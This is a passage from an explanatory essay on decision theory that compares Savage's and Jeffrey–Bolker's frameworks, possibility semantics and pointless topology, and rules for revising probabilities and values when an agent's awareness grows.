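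"A or not A" is true at every possibility. Each refinement of a possibility either has a further refinement at which A is true, which satisfies the rule for "or", or has none, in which case "not A" is already true at that refinement. The other laws of classical logic hold too, as long as each proposition obeys a condition that Holliday derives from the idea of refinement. The condition is that if every refinement of a possibility has a further refinement at which A is true, then A is already true at the possibility itself.

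For example, the possibilities could be finite sequences of coin tosses. Longer sequences refine shorter ones, and no sequence settles every toss. "Some toss lands heads" is then true even before the first toss, because any finite sequence can continue with heads. An endless run of tails would make it false, but that isn't one of the possibilities.

The same reasoning makes "some block is all heads" true before the first toss, although its probability is only 0.711. So the problem is not limited to events of probability zero, such as a fair coin landing tails forever. The possibilities in this example generate the completion of the coin algebra, which Bolker cannot use.

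To get his algebra, we have to choose the possibilities differently. We take them to be the algebra's possible propositions, and say that one refines another if the first implies the second. The rules above then give back exactly the original algebra, and a theorem that Holliday takes from work on set theory shows that this holds for every complete Boolean algebra. In the measure algebra, "no block is all heads" is now a possibility, so "some block is all heads" is no longer true at every possibility. Since the algebra is atomless, every possibility has a more specific refinement, so none is a world.

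An algebra can also be only partly made up of worlds. Holliday proves that every complete Boolean algebra divides into a part where every possible proposition contains an atom and a part with no atoms, either of which may be empty. If an agent gives a probability of one in a billion to an exact deterministic hypothesis, and all its other hypotheses can be divided forever, its algebra has one world.

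The approach extends to statements about what must or might be the case. The usual theory, Saul Kripke's, interprets "necessarily A" as "A is true in every accessible world", where accessibility is a relation between worlds. Holliday (2025), in *Possibility Frames and Forcing for Modal Logic*, replaces the worlds with possibilities and shows that structures without worlds can characterize a large family of logics, including the most familiar ones. They can also characterize infinitely many logics that Kripke's structures cannot.

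A believer in worlds can answer that every possibility extends to an ultrafilter, so possibilities are just sets of worlds. The extension exists if we assume enough of the axiom of choice, but it doesn't affect which propositions are true at a possibility. Holliday also shows that we can represent any Boolean algebra using possibilities without assuming that axiom, whereas representing all of them using worlds requires a form of it. These results answer the objection that propositions are unintelligible unless we first suppose that there are worlds, though they don't establish that reality is incomplete.

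### Situation semantics and pointless topology

Demski says that philosophers call the approach without worlds "situation semantics", and that in mathematics it brings pointless topology to mind. The comparison with situation semantics is loose. Jon Barwise and John Perry, who developed that theory in the early 1980s, evaluated sentences at situations, which are limited parts of reality, such as what is happening in a kitchen. Like possibilities, situations leave many questions open, but they follow a different logic. If Anna is cooking in the kitchen, that situation makes "Anna is cooking" true. It does not make "Anna is cooking, and it is either raining in Beijing or not" true, because nothing in the kitchen concerns the weather in Beijing. In a Boolean algebra the two sentences express the same proposition, so an agent in Jeffrey's theory has to rank them equally.

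Situation semantics is also compatible with complete worlds, because a situation may be part of one. Holliday treats it as a separate theory of partial states and leaves the comparison with his own theory, possibility semantics, to others. Possibility semantics is much closer to Jeffrey and Bolker than situation semantics is, because its propositions form a Boolean algebra and its possibilities can be refined indefinitely without reaching a world.

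The comparison with pointless topology is more exact than Demski's passing remark suggests. Topology, the study of continuity and nearness, usually begins with a set of points and counts some of its subsets as open regions, such as an interval without its endpoints. Pointless topology begins with the regions and how they combine. Johnstone (1983), in *The Point of Pointless Topology*, requires that one can take the union of any number of regions and the overlap of any two, and that overlapping A with a union gives the same result as overlapping A with each member and then taking the union. A structure that satisfies these conditions is a locale. Every complete Boolean algebra satisfies them, with "or" for union and "and" for overlap, so Bolker's algebra is a locale.

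Johnstone also defines the points of a locale. In effect, a point is a consistent selection of regions that, whenever it includes a union, even an infinite one, includes at least one of the regions in the union. In a Boolean algebra, such a selection is an ultrafilter that respects infinite disjunctions, and therefore infinite conjunctions too. The halving argument showed that Bolker's algebra has no such ultrafilter, so it is a locale with no points. nLab's *locale*, an entry in an online mathematical encyclopedia, mentions that locales may have no points.

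The commenter objected that pointless topology has a different motivation, since it is designed to reproduce ordinary topology and the Jeffrey–Bolker theory is not designed to reproduce other decision theories. That is fair as far as motivation goes. Johnstone's two main reasons for using locales are that they combine better than spaces of points do and that many theorems about them don't need the axiom of choice. If one accepts the axiom, large classes of locales have enough points, and he says that working with them is then ordinary topology in disguise. Bolker's algebra, unlike these locales, has no points even if one accepts the axiom.

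The open regions of the line segment, however, do have points. *Topological metaphysics* (2020), an essay on the philosophical meaning of locales, interprets open regions as propositions that someone could verify. A measurement of finite precision could verify that a point lies between 0.29 and 0.31, but not that it lies exactly at 0.3. Yet the essay explains how to recover every position from the intervals whose endpoints are fractions, by identifying a position with the set of all such intervals around it. This recovers uncountably many positions from countably many intervals. So starting from propositions does not by itself prevent us from recovering worlds.

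Whether we can recover points depends on whether we ignore propositions of probability zero. Consider the propositions that the point is more than 1/10 away from 0.3, more than 1/100 away, more than 1/1000 away, and so on. Their disjunction is "the point is not exactly at 0.3". If we work with open regions, this disjunction is the segment with a gap at 0.3, so a selection of the regions around 0.3 can consistently leave out both the disjunction and every disjunct. In the measure algebra, the gap has length zero, so the disjunction is certain and every ultrafilter must contain it. But an ultrafilter that closes in on 0.3 contains none of the disjuncts. Bolker's algebra thus loses its points when it discards propositions of probability zero, which an agent cannot rank under the averaging condition.

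## How does this differ from a utility function on complete world-states?

Bolker's theory derives a utility function on points only at the end. Most decision theory starts with utilities for very specific things and values everything else by averaging over them. In Savage's theory these things are consequences, and in a simpler version they are world-states, or complete descriptions of how everything is.

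### Acts, states and consequences

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, the second edition of his 1954 book, introduces his theory with an omelet. You have five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, possibly rotten, still in its shell. If you break it into the bowl, you get a six-egg omelet if it is good, and no omelet and five wasted eggs if it is rotten. If you break it into a saucer first, you get a six-egg or a five-egg omelet, with a saucer to wash either way. You could also throw the egg away. The condition of the egg is the state, and each act has one consequence in each state. Savage identifies an act with the function that assigns these consequences. If u is the utility of consequences, an act f is worth

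U(f) = P(s₁) × u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂) × u(f(s₂)) + …

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states.

A state has to settle everything that the consequences depend on. Savage distinguishes four states instead of two when you don't know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet. Schipper's *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow's definition, under which anyone who knew the true state would know the consequences of every action. Such a state is still not a complete world, which also includes what you do and therefore the consequence.

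In the world-state version, each world w has a probability P(w) and a utility U(w). A proposition A is a set of worlds, and its desirability is their average utility, weighted by probability:

des(A) = (the sum of P(w) × U(w) over the worlds in A) / P(A)

### Jeffrey's formula holds in both pictures

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a choice between buying lemonade and buying cocoa for the weekend, when the weather is uncertain. Suppose that only the drink and the weather matter, so that four worlds are enough:

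| World | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Lemonade, hot | 0.3 | 10 |
| Lemonade, cold | 0.2 | 2 |
| Cocoa, hot | 0.3 | 1 |
| Cocoa, cold | 0.2 | 8 |

Lemonade has desirability (0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 2) / 0.5 = 6.8, and cocoa has 3.8. Since you are equally likely to buy either, the weekend is worth 0.5 × 6.8 + 0.5 × 3.8 = 5.3. If we divide it by weather instead, hot weather is worth 5.5 and cold weather 5, and the total is still 0.6 × 5.5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5.3. The products P(w) × U(w) add up to the same total however we group the worlds. Anyone with a utility function on worlds therefore obeys Jeffrey's formula, so the formula gives no reason to prefer either picture.

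Savage's formula uses the plain probability of each state, while Jeffrey's uses the probability given the act. Here the results agree, since hot weather has probability 0.6 whatever you buy. They can disagree when the act is evidence about the state. In an example from the encyclopedia, someone who enjoys smoking is deciding whether to quit. Her lifespan seems a natural choice of state, but smoking changes its probability, so Savage would have to use something that smoking doesn't affect, such as how her body is disposed to react to it. Jeffrey can divide the cases by lifespan. Because it uses probabilities given the act, his formula also ranks "I act nice" above "I act nasty" in the case of the twins.

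### Savage needs endless division too

Savage's sixth postulate, P6, plays a role very similar to that of atomlessness in Bolker's theory, so atomlessness is not what separates the two theories. If you prefer one act to another, P6 requires that, for any consequence, however terrible, the states can be divided into finitely many events, each so improbable that changing either act to have that consequence in any one of them would not reverse your preference.

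Savage defends this with a coin-tossing example. Suppose you prefer lemonade, at 6.8, to cocoa, at 3.8, and the terrible consequence is worth −1000. You toss a fair coin several times, and buying lemonade now brings disaster if every toss lands heads. With eight tosses, the risk of disaster lowers lemonade's expected utility by about 3.9, so cocoa is better. With nine, it lowers it by about 2, so you still prefer lemonade. Savage adds that the coin need not be fair, as long as you can choose a coin and a number of tosses that leave your preference unchanged.

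Savage proves from his postulates that every event has a part with any given fraction of its probability. Single states are still atoms in his collection of events, but each has probability zero. If we ignore events of probability zero, as Bolker does, every remaining event can be divided forever. Savage remarks that he could have used an abstract algebra of events with no states in it. The events could then be propositions in a language that cannot completely describe a state. His theory would then not need complete states, though it would still need consequences.

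| | Savage | Utility on complete worlds | Jeffrey and Bolker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent ranks | Every function from states to consequences | Worlds and sets of worlds | Possible propositions |
| What has a basic utility | Consequences | Worlds | Nothing |
| What must divide endlessly | Events | Nothing | Propositions |
| What the ranking determines | One probability, and utility up to a choice of zero and unit | Nothing needs determining, since probability and utility are given | Probability and desirability up to Bolker's transformations |

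### Specific outcomes and impossible acts

Savage's third postulate, which the encyclopedia calls State Neutrality, is that learning the state never changes which of two consequences you prefer. He considers someone who is going on a picnic and can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. She prefers the suit, but would prefer the racket if she learned that the picnic was not near water. Savage concludes that consequences are more specific than owning a suit, such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach with a new racket while one's friends swim.

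"I drink lemonade" fails for the same reason. You prefer lemonade to cocoa in hot weather but not in cold, so the consequences must mention the weather, as in "I drink lemonade in hot weather". If sharing a drink with a friend matters, and the friend likes only one of the two drinks, the consequences must mention the friend as well.

This creates a problem, because Savage also requires you to rank every function from states to consequences. With two kinds of weather and two drinks, there are four consequences and 4² = 16 functions. One of them gives you lemonade in hot weather if it is cold. Only four of the 16 match each consequence with the right weather. The problem gets worse as the descriptions become finer:

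| Kinds of weather | Functions to rank | Functions that make sense |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 216 | 8 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 16 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 32 |

Broome calls the requirement the rectangular field assumption. According to the encyclopedia, it creates an internal tension in Savage's theory, because specifying outcomes in enough detail to make his axioms plausible also makes his domain absurd.

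The same problem arises with Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if two acts have the same consequences in some event, your preference between them should not depend on what those consequences are. Suppose you can choose between $2,400 for certain and a ticket that pays $2,500 with probability 0.33, $2,400 with probability 0.66 and nothing otherwise. Many people take the certain money, partly because winning nothing would be worse after turning it down. To account for this, we can replace the consequence "nothing" with "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400". But Savage's domain then includes an act that has this consequence in one state and "$2,400 for certain" in all the others, even though the act does not make the money certain.

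Perhaps you can rank these acts anyway. You could treat lemonade in hot weather as a pleasure of size 10 and ask how much you would like a pleasure of that size on a cold day. This works if you already think of consequences as quantities of value that can be moved between states. It is less useful if your preferences are supposed to show that you value things this way.

Complete worlds are poorly suited to be consequences in Savage's theory. He defines a preference between two consequences as a preference between two constant acts, each of which has the same consequence in every state. A complete world specifies the state, so it can occur in only one state, and no constant act can yield it if there is more than one. An agent may well have a utility function on worlds, but it cannot be derived from Savage's axioms.

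### Whose beliefs are in an outcome?

Complete worlds nevertheless best fit Savage's idea of a consequence, whose value depends on nothing further. Broome objected that even the value of a refreshing swim depends on the chance of cramp, but grants that complete possible worlds are "plausible candidates" for outcomes.

Savage largely agreed about ordinary consequences. He imagines a man named Jones deciding whether to spend a thousand dollars on a sedan, spend it on a convertible, or keep the money. Each option seems to guarantee a particular enjoyment, but the convertible is worth more if Jones gets the long vacation in warm country he hopes for, and either car is a mistake if his family soon needs money for a medical emergency. A consequence, Savage writes, is "an idealization that can perhaps never be well approximated". He accepted that what we treat as consequences in practice are really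 uncertain acts in a larger world.

Broome's interest in this comes from a question about groups. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if everyone's preferences and society's preferences obey expected utility theory, and society prefers whatever everyone prefers, then society's utility is the sum of the individuals' utilities. Theorems of this kind that allow people's probabilities to differ also imply that society's preferences can meet these conditions only if everyone's probabilities agree.

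Suppose Anna and Ben are each 85 percent sure of winning a lawsuit against the other. Winning is worth 1 and losing −2, after costs, and settling is worth 0. Each expects 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−2) = 0.55 from going to court, so both prefer it. But one of them must lose, so their combined payoff from court is −1. It seems odd for a judge who cares about both to send them to court because they agree, when the agreement comes from incompatible beliefs.

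The "ex post" approach avoids this by requiring society to respect unanimous preferences about outcomes, but not about uncertain prospects. The judge considers only "Anna wins" and "Ben wins", and can recommend settling. The argument for the approach is that democracy may require society to defer to what people want without requiring it to defer to what they believe.

Broome replies that this requires outcomes for which people's preferences don't depend on their beliefs. How much Anna wants to win, for example, depends on how likely she thinks an appeal is. Since he holds that no proposition in Bolker's algebra can serve as an outcome, he concludes that the ex post approach is impossible there.

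This conclusion goes further than atomlessness does, because a proposition can divide forever without its parts differing in value, as the student's university places do. Even where values vary, the judge can do without outcomes. She could rank A above B whenever everyone ranks every possible part of A above every possible part of B. People's probabilities for the parts don't affect this rule, as long as they agree about which propositions are possible. "Anna wins" would rarely pass the test, because some ways she could win are terrible. More specific propositions would pass it, since we can keep dividing until the values within each part are nearly equal for everyone. So Broome is right that everyday outcomes mix wants with beliefs, but this doesn't make them impossible to separate in an atomless algebra.

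Broome also finds that Harsanyi's theorem is harder to prove in Bolker's theory. His proof assumes that everyone's desirabilities are unbounded above and below. It also assumes that, for anything one person cares about, some other proposition is just as good or bad for her and neutral for everyone else. If Anna dreads nuclear war, there must be something she dreads as much that everyone else is indifferent to. Broome calls this implausible. He suspects that other versions of the theorem may hold only because they use preferences about impossible gambles, and he takes this as a reason to be cautious about the theorem.

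### Ranking only what the agent thinks possible

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and ben_levinstein, 2025) turns the complaint about impossible acts into a general case for Jeffrey's framework. It proposes two requirements for a model of an agent who is part of the physical world. Richness requires the model to include every proposition the agent can entertain, even those about herself, and austerity requires it to include only what she thinks is possible.

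In Savage's theory, an agent has probabilities for states but not for her own acts, so she can't have any degree of belief in "I will take the stroll". She must also rank acts such as one that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. In Jeffrey's theory, her acts are propositions like any others, and the algebra doesn't have to include a proposition linking rain to nuclear war.

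Herrmann and colleagues distinguish a framework for describing an agent's beliefs and desires from a rule for choosing. One can use Jeffrey's framework and still choose by a causal rule, which counts only what an act would bring about. The case of the twins is therefore an objection to the rule of maximizing desirability, not to ranking propositions.

In the comments on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, readers objected that Savage's theory can be made rich by stretching what counts as a state, an act or a consequence, and that Jeffrey and Bolker demand a more elaborate set of preferences than Savage does. Another objection concerned regret. Suppose you choose room A and then discover that room B had the $100. You are now certain that you didn't enter B, so austerity seems to exclude the thought that you should have. The reply was that this thought is usually a lesson for the next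 choice between similar rooms, but that not every thought about what might have been can be explained this way.

The two requirements also count against Bolker's version of Jeffrey's theory. Herrmann and colleagues treat events of probability zero as impossible. But Bolker's algebra leaves out the thought that a fair coin will land heads forever, so it fails the richness requirement. It also includes infinite disjunctions that the agent cannot express, which goes against the spirit of austerity. Ranking just the propositions the agent has considered would satisfy both requirements better, even if there are only finitely many and some are atoms.

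So the argument supports using propositions instead of Savage's acts, but it doesn't support the claim that propositions can be divided endlessly. It also doesn't rule out a utility function on worlds, because such a function can cover only the worlds the agent thinks possible, and those worlds can include her acts. The objection to complete worlds is that nobody can entertain one.

### What the impossible acts are for

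Savage's large domain has an important benefit. Someone is holding a brown egg and a white egg, and we want to know which he thinks is more likely to be good. Savage proposes offering him a dollar if he picks one and it turns out to be good, and replacing both eggs with good ones whatever happens. Since he ends up with good eggs either way, his choice affects only whether he wins the dollar, so it shows which egg he thinks is more likely to be good.

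Bolker's test for equal probability could not show which of two university places the student with three atoms thought she was more likely to get. Savage could find out by asking which of the two she would rather bet a dollar on, if a dollar were worth the same to her in either case. Her preferences about all such bets fix a single probability function, and they fix her utilities once we choose a zero and a unit.

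This precision depends on the prize having the same value in every state. Suppose Jones thinks his vacation is as likely as not, and the convertible is worth 10 to him with the vacation and 5 without it. We offer him a choice between the car if the vacation happens, which is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, and the car if it doesn't, which is worth 0.5 × 5 = 2.5. He takes the first offer, so by Savage's test he thinks the vacation is more likely than not. If we treat the car as a consequence with a fixed utility of 7.5, the probability that fits his choices is 2/3, because 2/3 × 7.5 = 5 and 1/3 × 7.5 = 2.5. Even if his preferences satisfy all of Savage's postulates, the unique probability they determine is wrong.

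Savage discovered this problem himself. He thought the risk of being misled was remote, but he knew of no practical test for it and called that "ground for caution". Two consequences whose value really was the same in every state would be enough to prevent the error, and Gaifman and Liu's simpler version of Savage's theory requires little more than that. But Broome's argument about the swim implies that even two are hard to find unless outcomes are specific enough to include everything that matters.

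Jeffrey's theory avoids this mistake because Jones can rank "convertible and vacation" and "convertible and no vacation" separately. But as a result, his preferences only partly determine his probabilities. Bolker's transformations raise the probability of the better propositions and adjust their values to compensate, much as happened when we treated the car as a fixed prize.

Savage's domain also limits how good or bad things can be. If utility had no upper limit, we could construct an act that yields a consequence worth at least 2 if a fair coin first lands heads on the first toss, at least 4 if on the second, at least 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds at least 1 to the act's expected utility, which is therefore infinite. Savage's domain includes every such act, and he and Fishburn later found that his postulates imply a bounded utility. Broome points out that we can't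 construct this gamble out of arbitrary propositions in Jeffrey's theory, where propositions keep the probabilities they already have, so desirabilities can be unbounded.

*A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (Bradley 2006) shows how to get Savage's precision without the impossible acts. Bradley extends Jeffrey's propositions with conditional prospects such as "if it is hot, we drink lemonade, and if it is cold, we drink cocoa". If the probability of heat is 0.6 and the two outcomes have values 10 and 8, this prospect has value 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, the same value that Savage's formula gives the corresponding act. Savage's formula applies to conditionals and Jeffrey's to disjunctions, so Bradley concludes that the two are parts of one theory.

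Bradley's algebra excludes the nonsensical acts. It treats "if it is cold, then B" as the same prospect as "if it is cold, then it is cold and B". When B is "we drink lemonade in hot weather", "it is cold and B" is impossible, so the algebra identifies the whole conditional with the impossible proposition, which no one has to rank. Of the 16 functions in the lemonade example, the 12 that mismatch the weather all become this proposition, and the other four remain.

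Given some further assumptions about the agent's preferences, a ranking of these prospects determines a unique probability, and desirability up to a choice of scale. Bradley takes the probability of "if A then B" to be the probability of B given A. David Lewis and others proved that this cannot be true in general if conditionals are ordinary propositions that obey all the usual laws of probability, so Bradley has to give up the claim that conditionals form a Boolean algebra. His proof also assumes that the agent can always find two further prospects, such as heads on each of two fair coins, that are each as credible as their negations, are independent of each other, and make no difference to how she values the prospects she is comparing.

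## What happens when a reasoner discovers new distinctions?

Bradley's conditional prospects, like every proposition discussed so far, come from a fixed stock of concepts. But people acquire new concepts, and this can affect what they want. *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), by the economists Karni and Vierø, develops an influential theory of how preferences should respond. One of their examples is Columbus, who presumably considered drowning, turning back and reaching India, but could not have considered discovering a new continent.

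Philosophers call the discovery of new distinctions awareness growth. It differs from ordinary learning, in which a person finds out which of the possibilities she already had in mind is true.

### Refinement, expansion and replacement

In an example from Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, you are going to a cinema and know only that tonight's film is French or German and that it is a thriller or a comedy. You have four possibilities in mind. If it then occurs to you that the dialogue might be easy or hard to follow, each of the four divides in two. This is refinement. If it occurs to you instead that the film might be a drama, you keep the four possibilities and add a French drama and a German drama. This is expansion.

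After a refinement, the old Boolean algebra is part of the new one, so "and", "or" and "not" work on the old propositions as before. An expansion changes "not". For example, "not a thriller" used to be the same proposition as "a comedy", but now it also covers dramas. "A thriller or a comedy" had to be true before the expansion, but now it may be false.

A more drastic change is replacement, in which some old concepts have no exact counterpart among the new ones. In Newton's physics, two distant events either happen at the same moment or do not, but in Einstein's, whether they do depends on how the observer is moving. Someone who wanted two distant events to happen at the same moment has to decide what she now wants, because she can't simply divide the old proposition into more specific ones.

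### Endless division and unfinished concepts

Bolker's algebra doesn't model an agent whose concepts are unfinished. Every proposition in it leaves something open, but the agent has already ranked every way of settling what is open. Suppose someone values a swim at 10 and has never thought of cramp. If her algebra contains "I swim and get cramp", she has already ranked it and has nothing to discover. If her algebra doesn't contain it, the algebra can still be atomless, because coin tosses can divide "I swim" forever without any mention of cramp. When she learns of cramp, she moves to a different algebra, and nothing in Bolker's theory connects her old ranking with her new one.

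A growing series of finite algebras describes the reasoner better. Each algebra contains the one before it, and its atoms are the most specific propositions she can formulate at that stage. Combining all the stages gives a limit algebra, which is atomless exactly when she eventually divides every atom. If "rain, late train, library open" is an atom at some stage and she never divides it, it is also an atom of the limit.

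The limit contains little information about her concepts, because all atomless algebras with countably many propositions have the same structure. Endless questions about swimming lead to the same structure as endless coin tosses. Like the coin algebra, the limit is not complete, so Bolker's theorem doesn't apply to it.

Her rankings need a limit as well. If each new ranking preserved the previous one, we could combine them all, because any two propositions in the limit algebra appear together at some stage and would keep their order afterward. But a new concept can change how she compares two old propositions.

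### Is the swim worth 10 or 9.5?

The swimmer now learns that cramp has probability 0.02 if she swims, and she values a swim with cramp at −15. The desirability formula allows her to respond in at least two ways:

| Proposition | Before | If "swim without cramp" takes over the old value | If "I swim" keeps the old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I swim | 10 | 9.5 | 10 |
| I swim without cramp | – | 10 | 10.51 |
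| I swim with cramp | – | −15 | −15 |

The average of 9.5 comes from the first section. For the average to stay at 10, "swim without cramp" must have a value of (10 + 0.3) / 0.98, or about 10.51. The choice between the two averages matters if she could play tennis instead and values that at 9.8, because she should swim if the average is 10 and play tennis if it is 9.5.

The formula can't settle the question, because it relates values that an agent has at the same time. The answer depends on where the 10 came from. If she imagined a pleasant swim and asked herself how much she would enjoy it, then 10 was really the value of a swim without cramp, and she should lower the value of swimming to 9.5.

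Suppose instead that she had kept a diary of 100 swims and rated each one, and the ratings averaged 10. Two of the swims were dreadful, for reasons she didn't understand, and she rated each of them −15, so the other 98 must average 10.51. When she learns what cramp is, she can explain the two bad swims, but the average is still 10, because it already included the effect of cramp before she had the concept.

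Mixed cases give answers in between. If one swim in 100 in her diary involved a cramp, but the true rate is two in 100, then the swims without a cramp average about 10.25, and swimming is worth about 9.75.

Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, discusses an agent who always values a coarse outcome at the average of the finer outcomes it covers, including those she is unaware of. He doubts that this is realistic, since it is unclear how she could take account of outcomes she cannot conceive of. The diary is one way, but it works only if she has already experienced the finer outcomes in roughly the right proportions, so it doesn't help with a danger she has never experienced.

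If she revises values with each discovery, her rankings may have no limit. Swimming is now worth 9.5, so she prefers tennis at 9.8. Then she learns that swimmers there have a 0.05 probability of seeing dolphins, which would make the swim worth 18. If a swim without dolphins is still worth 9.5, the value of swimming rises to 0.95 × 9.5 + 0.05 × 18 = 9.925, and she prefers it again. If such reversals never stopped, there would be no final ranking of swimming and tennis, even though her algebras have a limit.

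### Keeping the ratios of old probabilities

Beliefs raise the same question as values. According to Mahtani's *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (2020), Bradley's answer is to change as little as possible. In his example, someone thinks tomorrow will be cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny, and also hot or cold. If she realizes that it might also be humid or not, her probability for "cold and cloudy" should stay the same, because finding her old categories too coarse gives her no reason to change her attitude to them. Applied to values, this reasoning leaves the value of the swim at 10.

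If she realizes instead that it might be misty, and that mist excludes the other four kinds of weather, she must give some probability to mist. Bradley says that the old probabilities should keep their ratios. Suppose she gave 0.4 to "rainy and cold" and 0.1 to "snowy and cold", and now gives 0.2 to mist. The old probabilities all shrink by a fifth, so these two become 0.32 and 0.08, and rain with cold is still four times as probable as snow with cold.

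Karni and Vierø call this rule reverse Bayesianism. Ordinary Bayesian updating undoes it, so if she later rules out mist, the probabilities return to 0.4 and 0.1.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from preferences. They define a state as a function that assigns a consequence to every available act. With two acts and two consequences, there are 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence gives 3² = 9 states, including the original four, so this is an expansion. Discovering a third act instead gives 2³ = 8 states and divides each original state into two, so this is a refinement.

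The agent maximizes expected utility at every stage, and two assumptions connect the stages. First, she ranks lotteries over the old consequences as she did before. Second, she keeps her ranking of any two acts that differ only in the old states, regardless of what they share in the new states. The probability ratios among old states and the utilities of old consequences therefore stay the same.

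If cramp is a new consequence, a swim without cramp keeps its value of 10, and the value of the act of swimming falls to 9.5. Bradley's reasoning about refinement gave the act a value of 10 because it treats the old proposition as having covered cramp all along. Karni and Vierø don't consider agents who divide an old consequence into finer ones.

They also leave open how probable the new states are. Karni and Vierø reply that Bayesian theory likewise tells people how to update their initial probabilities but not what these should be. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, show how an extra assumption can determine the new states' probabilities. Suppose someone believes that one drug never causes nausea and that another does with probability 0.4. She then learns that the first drug causes it with probability 0.1. Reverse Bayesianism reduces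 her old probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.54 and 0.36. If the effects of the two drugs are independent, the remaining 0.1 divides in the same proportion, into 0.06 and 0.04. Independence fails when acts share a risk. For example, the chances of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is.

### The other tenant and the other tails

Steele and Stefánsson deny that rational people must always keep the old ratios between their probabilities. Suppose you assume tonight's film is a thriller or a comedy, and you think it is twice as likely to be German as French. You then realize that it might be a drama, and that this cinema's dramas are always French. If you give drama a probability of 0.25, the thrillers and comedies share the other 0.75 in the old proportion, which gives 0.5 to German and 0.25 to French. Adding the French dramas raises French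 to 0.5, so it is now rational for you to think German and French equally likely.

Steele and Stefánsson therefore require the ratio of two propositions' probabilities to stay the same only when the discovery is irrelevant to how they compare. A discovery is irrelevant if the new possibility is incompatible with both propositions, or if supposing that it is true leaves their ratio unchanged. Drama is relevant to German and French because supposing it changes their ratio.

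Mahtani uses two cases to argue that no restriction of this kind will work. In one, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You give probability 0.5 to the landlord and 0.5 to Bob, so you also give 0.5 to "the singer is a tenant". Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant.

If every old ratio must stay the same, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally probable, so the other tenant gets probability zero. Steele and Stefánsson's restriction avoids this. The new possibility is incompatible with both "Bob" and "the landlord", so those two stay equally probable, while "a tenant" can become more probable. You could give 0.4 to the landlord, 0.4 to Bob and 0.2 to the other tenant, which seems reasonable.

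In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe the tails side always shows a lion, so you give probability 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to the lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. Stonehenge is incompatible with both heads and the lion, so the restricted rule keeps the probabilities of heads and the lion equal. If you gave each of them 0.4, tails would have probability 0.6, although you know the coin is fair. The sensible response is to keep heads at 0.5 and divide the other 0.5 between the lion and Stonehenge.

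| Case | Before | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Shower | landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| Coin | heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | heads 0.5, lion 0.4, Stonehenge 0.1 |

The propositions in the two cases are related in the same way and have the same old probabilities, so no rule that uses only this information can be right about both. Mahtani concludes that we must also consider a person's dispositions toward propositions that the person hasn't thought of.

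Before the swimmer learned of cramp, "I swim" and "I swim without cramp" were equivalent for her, just as "a tenant" and "Bob" were equivalent for you. If she based her value on imagining one pleasant kind of swim, it should stay with the narrower proposition, "I swim without cramp", as your probability for Bob should stay with Bob. A value based on 100 actual swims should stay with "I swim". It is like your probability for tails, which rests on the fairness of the coin whatever its engraving.

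One could try to save the original rule by having the agent first give the new possibility probability zero, which preserves all the ratios, and then raise its probability. Mahtani replies that the second step can't be Bayesian updating, which never raises a probability from zero. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes that the agent instead first revises her picture of the possibilities and then extends her beliefs to it. Roussos argues that we need a theory of the revision before we can formulate a rule such as reverse Bayesianism for the extension. For the swimmer, the revision would include deciding what her old proposition "I swim" has become. This proposal is right to treat the revision as the difficult step, though the swimmer still needs to know what her 10 was based on.

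De Canson argues in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* that all awareness growth is refinement, because it consists in becoming able to tell more possibilities apart. On this view, ordinary Bayesianism needs no amendment. In the film example, the reasoner would have had a catch-all possibility, "some other genre", all along, and thinking of drama would divide it. This works only if the catch-all already had nonzero probability.

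Steele and Stefánsson go furthest in the other direction, holding that even refinement and expansion are best understood as replacing the old possibilities with entirely new ones. Since every proposition may then relate differently to the others, they see no general way to separate the beliefs that a discovery affects from those it does not. In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, Pettigrew examines whether the usual arguments for updating on evidence can supply a rule for awareness growth, and finds that they do not carry over as one would expect.

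### States that can be refined

Dietrich proves a representation theorem for an agent whose concepts change, and it fits the growing series of finite algebras well. One of his examples is a planner deciding where on an island to build a nuclear power plant. She may not have thought of a tsunami at all, or she may have thought of one without considering which direction it would come from. In each context, the agent divides the possible states and outcomes in her own way, and she ranks the acts that she can describe in those terms. Dietrich gives six axioms modeled on Savage's, and shows that they hold exactly when the agent maximizes expected utility in every context and follows three rules between contexts:

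- The utilities of outcomes that she conceives of in both contexts differ only by a choice of zero and unit.
- The probabilities of events made up of states that she conceives of in both contexts keep their ratios.
- Enough events, such as the results of coin tosses and dice rolls, have the same probability in every context.

The axioms apply Savage's sure-thing principle across contexts. If two acts have the same consequences whenever it doesn't rain, the agent's preference between them must not depend on whether she treats dry weather as one state or divides it into 17.

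Savage requires that events can be divided into very improbable ones, which implies infinitely many states. Dietrich weakens this requirement so that the agent may have finitely many states at every stage, as long as she could move to a context with finer ones. For instance, she might add three rolls of a die to her description, which divides each state into 6³ = 216 finer ones. The theorem needs "refinable rather than (already) refined states", he writes. If there is only one context, his axioms become Savage's, and the third rule becomes the requirement that the agent's probabilities have no atoms.

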